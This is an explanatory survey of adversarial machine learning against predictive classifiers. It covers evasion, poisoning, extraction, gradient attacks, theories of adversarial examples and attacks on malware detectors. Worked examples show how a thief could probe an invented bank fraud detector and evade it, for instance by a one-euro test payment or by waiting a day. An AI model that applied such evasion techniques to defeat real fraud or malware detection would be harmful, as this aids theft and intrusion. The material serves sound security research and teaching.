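# Adversarial machine learning: evasion, poisoning and the limits of learned fraud detectors

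## Learned classifiers and the threats they face

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of ways to withstand those attacks. Examples include a spammer padding an advertisement with harmless words until a filter lets it through, and a thief keeping each stolen payment just small enough that the bank's software does not stop it. Both exploit a rule the program learned from past examples, without breaking into a computer or finding a mistake in the code. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use this difference to separate the field from ordinary computer security in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025. An older paper with the same title, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, grew out of a 2010 talk and described the field as still emerging.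 By July 2024 one preprint server alone held more than 11,000 papers on the subject from the previous three and a half years.

### From features to a decision

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign an input to a class. For a bank the classes are usually "legitimate" and "fraudulent". The program does not work on a payment as the customer sees it, with a name and a reason for paying. It works on a list of numbers computed from the payment, its features, and turns them into a single number, the score. An invented detector, small enough to check by hand, will serve as the example from here on:

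score = 0.4a + 0.5n + 2p − 5

Here a is the amount in thousands of euros, n is the number of payments the customer has made in the past day, and p is 1 if the payee is new and 0 otherwise. The bank flags every payment that scores 0 or more. Suppose a customer who has made two payments in the past day now sends 8,000 euros to someone new. The score is 3.2 + 1 + 2 − 5 = 1.2, so the bank flags the payment. The same amount sent to a landlord the customer has paid before scores −0.8 and goes through.

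In a real system, training finds the 0.4 and the 2. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account. The training set is a collection of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ holds the features of a past case and yᵢ its true label. A loss function ℓ gives 0 for a correct answer and a positive number for a wrong one. Training picks the function f, from a permitted family, that minimizes the total loss, Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). For the payment detector, the family is all weighted sums of three features, so training sets only four numbers: the three weights and the constant.

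The threshold, by contrast, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The naive Bayes spam filter that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) is an example. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word contributes the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and the contributions add up, much like the terms of the payment score, to the log-odds that the message is spam. If any correct decision is worth 1, letting spam through is worth −1, and blocking a legitimate message is worth −10, then blocking is the better choice only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, a probability of about 85%. If blocking a legitimate message is worth −1,000 instead, the probability must exceed about 99.8%.

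Dalvi and colleagues ran the filter at these settings on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At the lower penalty, it missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, a false positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier flags) of under 0.1%. At the higher penalty, it missed 165 spam messages and blocked one legitimate one.

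This kind of leniency also helps attackers. A thief who changes only the amount of the 8,000-euro payment has to cut it by a little over 3,000 euros to get it past the invented detector. If the bank raised its threshold from 0 to 1 in response to customer complaints, a cut of a little over 500 euros would be enough.

### What an accuracy figure assumes

Developers usually test a classifier on examples that they kept out of training. Dalvi and colleagues split their mail into ten parts and tested a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. This gives a fair estimate of how the filter performs on messages from the same source as the training messages. Applying that estimate to next month's mail requires assuming that future data will have the same distribution as the training set, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity.

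Stationarity often fails without any attack. People spend more in December, or a new payment app changes how often they pay. Shifts like these can hurt a detector, but they are not aimed at its weak spots, whereas an opponent who can see the detector's decisions will look for them. A thief whose payment is refused learns that something about it looked wrong, and one whose payment is accepted can repeat the method. The data that reach the classifier then depend on the classifier itself. Dalvi and colleagues point out that nearly all learning methods of the time assumed the source of the data was independent of whoever was analysing it. They list fraud detection among the fields where this assumption is false, since fraudsters learn to avoid whatever gave them away before.

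In their experiment, a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each message, choosing the words that counted most strongly towards "legitimate" and keeping all the original content. The filter had missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack, and now it missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, a much tighter restriction, the filter still missed 408. False positives stayed at two throughout because the legitimate mail was unchanged, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked messages would not have noticed the attack. The original figure of 94 was correct for unmodified spam, but a sensible spammer would no longer send that.

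This was close to a worst case, though, because the simulated spammer knew the filter completely, including the weight of every word. Few real spammers know that much. How much an attack like this proves about a deployed system depends on who the attacker is assumed to be.

### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, the claim that a detector resists attack has no definite meaning. The same detector may withstand a thief who can only guess how it works, but fail immediately against a former employee who has a copy of its weights.

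Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property of the system that the attack violates. An attack on integrity makes the classifier err in the attacker's favour, so that a fraudulent payment passes. An attack on availability makes the system useless to everyone else. At a bank, for example, a detector might block so many ordinary payments that staff switch it off. Barreno and colleagues had already described this outcome for network intrusion detectors. An attack on privacy extracts information about the people in the training data or about the model.

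Researchers usually classify attacks as white-box, black-box or grey-box, according to how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its training data, the form of the model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of this and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, and most fraud probably belongs in this group. Vassilev and colleagues name finance as a field where it matters whether the attacker knows the features, and someone whose card has been blocked abroad can guess a few of them. Researchers study white-box attacks even where no such attacker is likely, because a defence that withstands one should also withstand weaker attackers. Barreno and colleagues follow general security practice in assuming that the learning algorithm is public. They also doubt that keeping the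 training data secret helps much, since an attacker who knows the field can collect similar data.

The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs that the trained model receives. The attacker may also have query access, which means they can submit inputs and observe outputs. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can insert examples into the training set but can't choose their labels. Attackers who target banks often face this restriction, since the label on a payment tends to come from a customer's complaint or an investigator's finding.

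Put together, these place the main kinds of attack as follows.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What it violates | At a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | Control of the inputs | Integrity | A thief trims a payment until it scores below the threshold |
| Poisoning | During training | Control of some training data, or of the model or its code | Integrity or availability | A gang gets fraudulent payments into the records as legitimate |
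| Backdoor, a form of poisoning | During training and again in use | Usually control of both training data and inputs | Integrity | Any payment that carries a chosen reference passes |
| Model extraction | After training | Query access | Privacy of the model | Test payments reveal the scoring rule |
| Membership inference | After training | Usually query access | Privacy of the data | An outsider works out whether the training set held a given person's record |

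These are the attacks on what NIST calls predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. NIST's taxonomy covers generative systems, such as chatbots, separately and gives them their own set of attacks.

Filing model extraction under privacy makes sense for a company that rents out a model and wants to keep it secret. A thief has no interest in the model as such. Vassilev and colleagues say themselves that extraction is often a step towards some other attack, and the invented detector shows how short that step can be. Take a thief who knows the three features and knows that the score is a weighted sum, but knows none of the weights. The thief opens an account and moves money around. With no other payments that day, transfers to a new payee go through until the amount reaches 7,500 euros. To a familiar payee the limit is 12,500. With one earlier payment that day and a new payee, it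 is 6,250. So a new payee counts for as much as 5,000 euros and each earlier payment for as much as 1,250, and the bank's rule must be to flag whenever

a + 1.25n + 5p ≥ 12.5

This is the original rule divided through by 0.4. The thief never learns the 0.4 and doesn't need it. If each test payment halves the remaining range, ten payments narrow a limit from anywhere between 0 and 16,000 euros to within 16 euros, so about thirty are enough to find all three limits. The search is harder in practice because every payment that goes through raises n for the next one, so the thief must spread the tests over many days or many accounts. A run of refused transfers may also prompt a phone call from the bank.

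Larger models are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a thief only needs a copy that matches the bank's model on the payments the thief wants to make.

Many real attackers use simple methods. ID.me, a company whose face-recognition service checked identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, as people tried to claim pandemic unemployment benefits in other names. Vassilev and colleagues report that these attempts included masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. In 2022 federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service, as part of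 a 2.5-million-dollar fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier get them wrong. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A threat model that assumes attackers use those methods may be right for a stress test but describe very few of the system's current attackers.

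### From spam filters to deep networks

The NIST taxonomy traces the early work back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but the field developed around spam. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference at MIT that one learning spam filter could defeat another by automatically finding which words to add to a message. Dalvi and colleagues published their experiment that August and treated the contest as a game between classifier and adversary. They assumed that the adversary had perfect information, which Lowd and Meek soon called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Lowd and Meek asked instead how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it, and gave efficient procedures for classifiers that add up weighted features, whether quantities or yes-or-no facts. The payment detector is a classifier of this type, with amounts as quantities and its new-payee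 flag as a yes-or-no fact.

Barreno and colleagues published the first broad classification of attacks in 2006. They separated "causative" attacks, which influence the training data, from "exploratory" ones, which probe the finished system without altering its training. These categories roughly correspond to what are now called poisoning and evasion, though exploratory attacks also include extraction. They also classified attacks by whether they aimed at one particular case or any case that would serve, and by whether they violated integrity or availability. They warned that a system that keeps learning while in use lets an attacker steer what it learns, and that gradual steering may be hard to detect. They acknowledged that their proposed defences were speculative. The first known poisoning attack, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, dates from the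 same year.

Nearly all evasion work before 2013 concerned linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and for some years many researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to fool. Battista Biggio and colleagues, and independently Christian Szegedy and colleagues, ended that hope in 2013. They found that an attacker with access to a model's internals could work out how to alter an input by using the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Biggio's group defeated non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. Szegedy's group defeated the deep networks that had just begun to dominate image recognition, using changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice, and named such inputs "adversarial examples".

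## Adversarial examples

Szegedy's group framed the search for such an input as a minimisation problem. In their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), x is an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, f is the classifier, and l is a class other than the one f assigns to x. The attacker looks for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

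Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

If a thief changes only the amount of the 8,000-euro payment, the solution is to cut it by just over 3,000 euros, because the score of 1.2 divided by the weight of 0.4 per thousand euros is 3,000 euros. A deep network has no single weight to divide by, and Szegedy's group described the exact computation as hard in general. They approximated the solution by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), which balances the size of the change r against the network's loss on class l, and they searched for a suitable constant c.

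Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change within that limit succeeds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In a targeted attack, f(x′) must equal a class that the attacker chose. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the threat model allows, and p determines how to measure it. With p = 2 the measure is straight-line length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single feature, so every pixel in an image may change by up to ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also covers L₀, which counts how many features differ, regardless of by how much. Whether an input is vulnerable depends on the budget. For example,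 a thief who can cut the 8,000-euro payment by at most 2,000 euros has no adversarial example, but a thief who can cut it by 3,500 euros does.

The inequality omits the condition that the true class must stay the same. For pictures, a small ε ensures this, since a person would still give the altered picture its original label. Payments need no such limit, because reducing a theft from 8,000 euros to 4,990 does not make it legitimate. For payments, ε instead measures how much of the money the thief is willing to give up.

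### Errors, strange inputs and noise

An ordinary error is an unaltered input that the classifier gets wrong. The 94 spam messages that got past Dalvi and colleagues' filter unmodified were ordinary errors, and the other 387, which got past it only with added words, were adversarial examples.

Neural networks also make confident but meaningless predictions on inputs unlike anything in their training data, for a related reason. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Unlike an adversarial example, which starts from a real input and keeps its real label, noise has no correct digit that an attacker could make the network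 get wrong.

Random noise added to a real image is much less dangerous than an adversarial change of the same size. The reason is arithmetic, and a linear classifier of small colour images shows it. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 inputs. Suppose each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may move each input by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest value and the brightest. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

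3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

Someone who chooses each direction by tossing a coin gets terms that mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035

The chosen shift is about 55 times as large as the random one. If the score is a log-odds, the chosen shift multiplies the odds by almost seven, while the random one typically changes them by under 4%. The random shift would match the chosen one only if all 3,072 coin tosses came out right. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the chosen shift is εmn and the random one is about εm√n, so their ratio is about √n. For the payment detector's three features, √n is only 1.7. This is why the thief needs a change of thousands of euros, while someone attacking an image classifier can spread an invisible change over every pixel.

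The same arithmetic explains why adding noise during training gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in two ways, and the networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Finding the change with gradients

In a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on all the others, so no fixed list of weights tells the attacker which way to push. Near any given image, however, the gradient does. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which has four steps:

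1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the true label.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one number per input and measures how quickly the loss rises as that input increases. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust θ. Here θ stays fixed and the image moves.
3. Keep only the sign of each number.
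4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.

As a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack can ignore the sizes of the gradient components and use only their signs because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel can move by the full ε. If the loss were exactly linear in x, no other change within the limit could increase it more.

The method takes little more computation than one step of training. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test digits. A maxout network, a type of deep network then in common use, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits after a change of a quarter of the brightness range because the originals are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error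 rate of 87.15%.

Because a network's loss is not exactly linear, the gradient changes as the image moves, and several short steps do better than one long one. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. Π stands for projection, which moves any input outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which projection reduces to 108. If the gradient changes sign, the value starts to fall. The attacker can repeat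 the run from other starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

Attacks with more steps were more effective against a network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on worst-case altered inputs. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy by about ten points relative to the twenty-step result.

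Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst possible input. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found many separate peaks of the loss, all of similar height. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could exist that their searches had missed.

### Are networks too linear?

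Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, not because they are extremely non-linear, as researchers had first guessed. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, so the εmn calculation applies to them almost as it does to a linear classifier. One piece of evidence was the success of a method that treats the loss as linear. Another was that when an image was moved steadily along the chosen direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε. They also ruled out some rival explanations. For example, averaging twelve networks to cancel the quirks of each one still left an error rate of 91.1%.

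They compared these results with a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%. Deeper versions were hard to train, which fits their view that networks that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear account directly. A network of this kind divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It presents this as a refutation of the linear account, but the result refutes only the strict version.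 The account requires only that the network be nearly linear along the path, which is possible even with many crossings if the slope changes little at each.

A bigger weakness of this account is that linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training leaves a network sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person. Mądry and colleagues built their hardened network from the same nearly linear parts as ordinary networks, yet it resisted attacks that ordinary networks could not.

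### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function g from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

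E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts well on unmodified data, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label by changing the input within the perturbation budget.

Payments to new payees are more likely to be fraudulent, so the payment detector adds 2 to their score. A thief can avoid this increase by first sending the payee one euro, which passes easily. This raises n from two to three, but the payee is no longer new, so the 8,000-euro payment now scores 3.2 + 1.5 + 0 − 5 = −0.3 and goes through as a single payment.

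To show that image classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to any human. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though it still plainly showed a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. In one version they picked each new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a cat.

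| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the more striking of the two, because a network that learned what dogs look like from that data would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero. Only the small adversarial changes connected the pictures with correct labels, so those changes must have carried patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

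Gabriel Goh objected that a little information from visible features could leak into the random-label version and account for some of its accuracy. Leakage is less likely to explain the 43.7%, because in that version the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful about real images, which showed that the theory does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's particular weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that other causes might exist. Their experiment shows that fragile features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable, so a defender who fixed every bug would still have to deal with those features.

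### Geometry and the supply of data

Other researchers have studied whether any classifier that makes occasional mistakes must be vulnerable, whatever features it uses. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a problem with a known perfect solution. The classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors lay on the sphere itself, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples must be unlike real data.

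Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this comes to 2.33 / 22.4, or roughly 0.1. The best way to keep errors far from everything else is to gather them into a cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that holds even 1% of the surface must reach almost that far, and most points end up near its edge. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives similar bounds that hold whatever the shape of the boundary between classes.

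It is doubtful how far the sphere result applies to real data, and some of the contrary evidence comes from Gilmer and colleagues themselves. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a similarly accurate classifier to be harder to fool, with errors about five times as far away. Even for the spheres, the limit does not constrain a classifier that makes almost no errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to this with a modest amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain real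 adversarial images by itself.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes an argument that fits photographs better. Real images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly within that part and still be wrong just outside it, and a great many directions lead outside.

One of the sphere experiments supports the idea that training on more data helps. Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network whose decision depends on 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly exactly when all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. Training on a constant supply of new points put all 500 in that range. With a fixed set of a million points, well over half ended up outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the effects of the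 coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An attacker can stop them cancelling by shifting the point in the directions where the coefficients are too high.

More data did not rescue the deeper network, however, since its errors survived 50 million training points. Nor did a perfect start help. When Gilmer and colleagues began with correct coefficients and continued training, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss on test data was still falling. Training minimises average loss, and average loss is nearly blind to rare points. The relabelling experiment is a further objection, because patterns that help on fresh test images can't be accidents of a small sample. Shortage of data probably makes the problem worse without being its origin. (Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for simple models of data, that robust learning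 does need more examples.)

### Crowded representations

Since 2025 several researchers have looked for the cause in superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For instance, a network can represent three features in a plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. Increasing one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. Few features are active at once on normal inputs, so this interference stays small. But an attacker can increase many features slightly so that the interference adds up on one target, much as the tiny pixel shifts added up to 1.93.

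Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly and could not change it, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

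Stevinson and colleagues ran a cleaner test on small networks. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, projected gradient descent found changes that nearly matched those predicted by the geometry. In image classifiers with ten classes, interference between classes predicted the pattern of an attack well when the researchers forced the last layer through two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they allowed it ten (0.16). Attacks succeeded in both cases, so Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

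*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work with the fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues. On its account, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they are less crowded. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. If the same thing happens in ResNet18, lower superposition may be a by-product of robustness, and Gorton and Lewis's result for that network is weaker evidence that lower superposition causes robustness.

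No single explanation is generally accepted. For image classifiers, the relabelling experiment is the hardest evidence to explain away. The εmn sum and superposition both describe how an attacker produces a large effect from small changes.

### Why the same input fools different models

Adversarial examples often transfer: an input made to fool one model also fools another that the attacker has never seen. An attacker can therefore practise on a surrogate model they have built themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks trained on the same task learning roughly the same weights as a linear classifier would, so that changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. In their test, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network agreed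 with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that later researchers did not find adversarial directions aligned with the weights in models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

According to the fragile-features account, the same adversarial example can fool models with different weights, because fragile patterns belong to the data and any model trained on similar data is likely to learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their fixed-rule dataset, whose altered images came from one network. Adversarial examples from that network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the dataset.

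Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between features in the data and trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations across the whole dataset forced both networks into almost the same arrangement. In these networks at least, the structure of the data determined how often attacks transferred.

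How the surrogate was trained also affects how well attacks transfer. Attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network barely affected the hardened network, leaving its accuracy at 86.0%, while attacks made on a second hardened copy reduced it to 64.2%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found, across 36 models, that examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. A developer who publishes a hardened model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate.

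These are all rates over many inputs. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a single example would fool an unseen model. This matters little to an attacker who can send thousands of inputs and needs only some to work, but it matters much more to a thief with one stolen card, which the bank may block after the first refusal.

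## Evasion with inputs that must stay valid

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a trained classifier. Adversarial examples are one way to do this, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have others. A phisher, who builds fake login pages to collect passwords, may design a page unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the page may pass even though nobody altered it to fool the classifier. A malware author may find a route that no scanner covers.

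An adversarial example does not guarantee evasion. The attacks in the previous section produce a list of numbers that the classifier gets wrong, but a thief can use that list only if some real payment has those numbers and still moves the money.

### From numbers back to real objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized this difficulty in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as payments, programs or messages. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier reads. A mapping φ takes an object z to its features, x = φ(z). A gradient attack computes a change δ in feature space. The attacker must then find a real object z′ for which φ(z′) = x + δ, but such an object may not exist or may be impractical to find. This is rarely a problem with images, because an attacker can set every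 pixel separately. A phone app's features, by contrast, might include whether it asks for permission to read text messages and whether its code contains a certain web address. To change either feature, the attacker must change the app's code and keep it able to run.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on the altered object z′. The attacker can make only certain changes, and may, for example, be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any. The object must keep its meaning, so malware must still do its damage and a spam message must still sell something. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive any automatic cleaning before it reaches the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of code that can never run.

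Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker didn't want to change. Someone who adds a harmless-looking function to an app must also add whatever that function needs to work, so the features become x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. These can raise or lower the score, and for software the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. The one-euro payment in the previous section had such a side effect, because it raised n as well as lowering p.

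Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that if no feature change that real objects could produce fools the classifier, no real object will fool it either. The converse requires that the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a valid object. An attack on feature vectors alone therefore shows only that evasion may be possible.

*Phantomware* (2026) considers the extreme case in which a detector flags every variant that preserves a malware program's malicious function. No search method can then find a variant that evades the detector. This is true by definition. A detector that flagged every file would meet the condition, so the argument leaves open whether any useful detector does.

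### Malware that must still run

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, a detector of Android malware that adds up weights for yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. Their tool took working pieces of code from harmless apps, chosen for features that DREBIN counted towards "harmless", and inserted them into malware. It put each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the added code never ran and the malicious behaviour didn't change. Automatic analysis can't easily recognise that the condition is false, so software that strips out dead code would not remove the added pieces.

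The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330, or about 90%. Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features, caught 4,108, or 69%. For both detectors, the tool produced an evading version of every caught app that it could process without crashing. Altering the code took under 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

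Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this hardly made the attack more difficult, because one transplanted piece of code can add several features at once. Earlier tests measured the attacker's effort by the number of features changed, so they overestimated the protection Sec-SVM provided.

The 100% success rate leaves out the apps on which the tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues also checked only that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, and otherwise relied on the design of the attack to keep the malware working. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that keeping altered Android malware functional is still "far from being solved", and that incomplete tests have made earlier attacks look more practical than they were. The result is strong evidence that the two classifiers were weak, but it is less reliable as a guide to how much working malware such a tool would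 produce.

### Splitting a payment

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on attacks against classifiers of tabular data, such as payment records. It describes three kinds of constraint on features. The attacker can't change some features, such as a date of birth or the age of the victim's bank account. Others can take only certain values, and others depend on each other, as a total depends on its parts. In the invented payment detector, n must be a whole number, p must be 0 or 1, and every payment that goes through raises n for the next. An attack that ignored these rules could get the 8,000-euro payment past the detector by cutting n from 2 to just under −0.4.

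Among the valid changes, some cost the attacker more than others. Lowd and Meek give attack cost a simple form. If x* is the input the attacker would ideally use, and cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit, then an altered input x costs

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

The attacker wants the input that gets past the classifier with the least effort. If the classifier adds up weighted features, and each feature can change freely, the easiest attack changes only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the effort of changing it.

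In the payment example, cutting the amount lowers the score by 0.4 for every 1,000 euros the thief gives up. The thief could also wait a day, until the two earlier payments drop out of the count, which lowers the score by 1. If the thief values the extra risk of discovery at 200 euros, waiting lowers the score far more per euro. But waiting brings n to zero and leaves the score at 0.2. Because n can't fall any further, the thief must also change a second feature, cutting the amount by a little over 500 euros. The total cost is about 700 euros, compared with 3,000 for cutting the amount alone.

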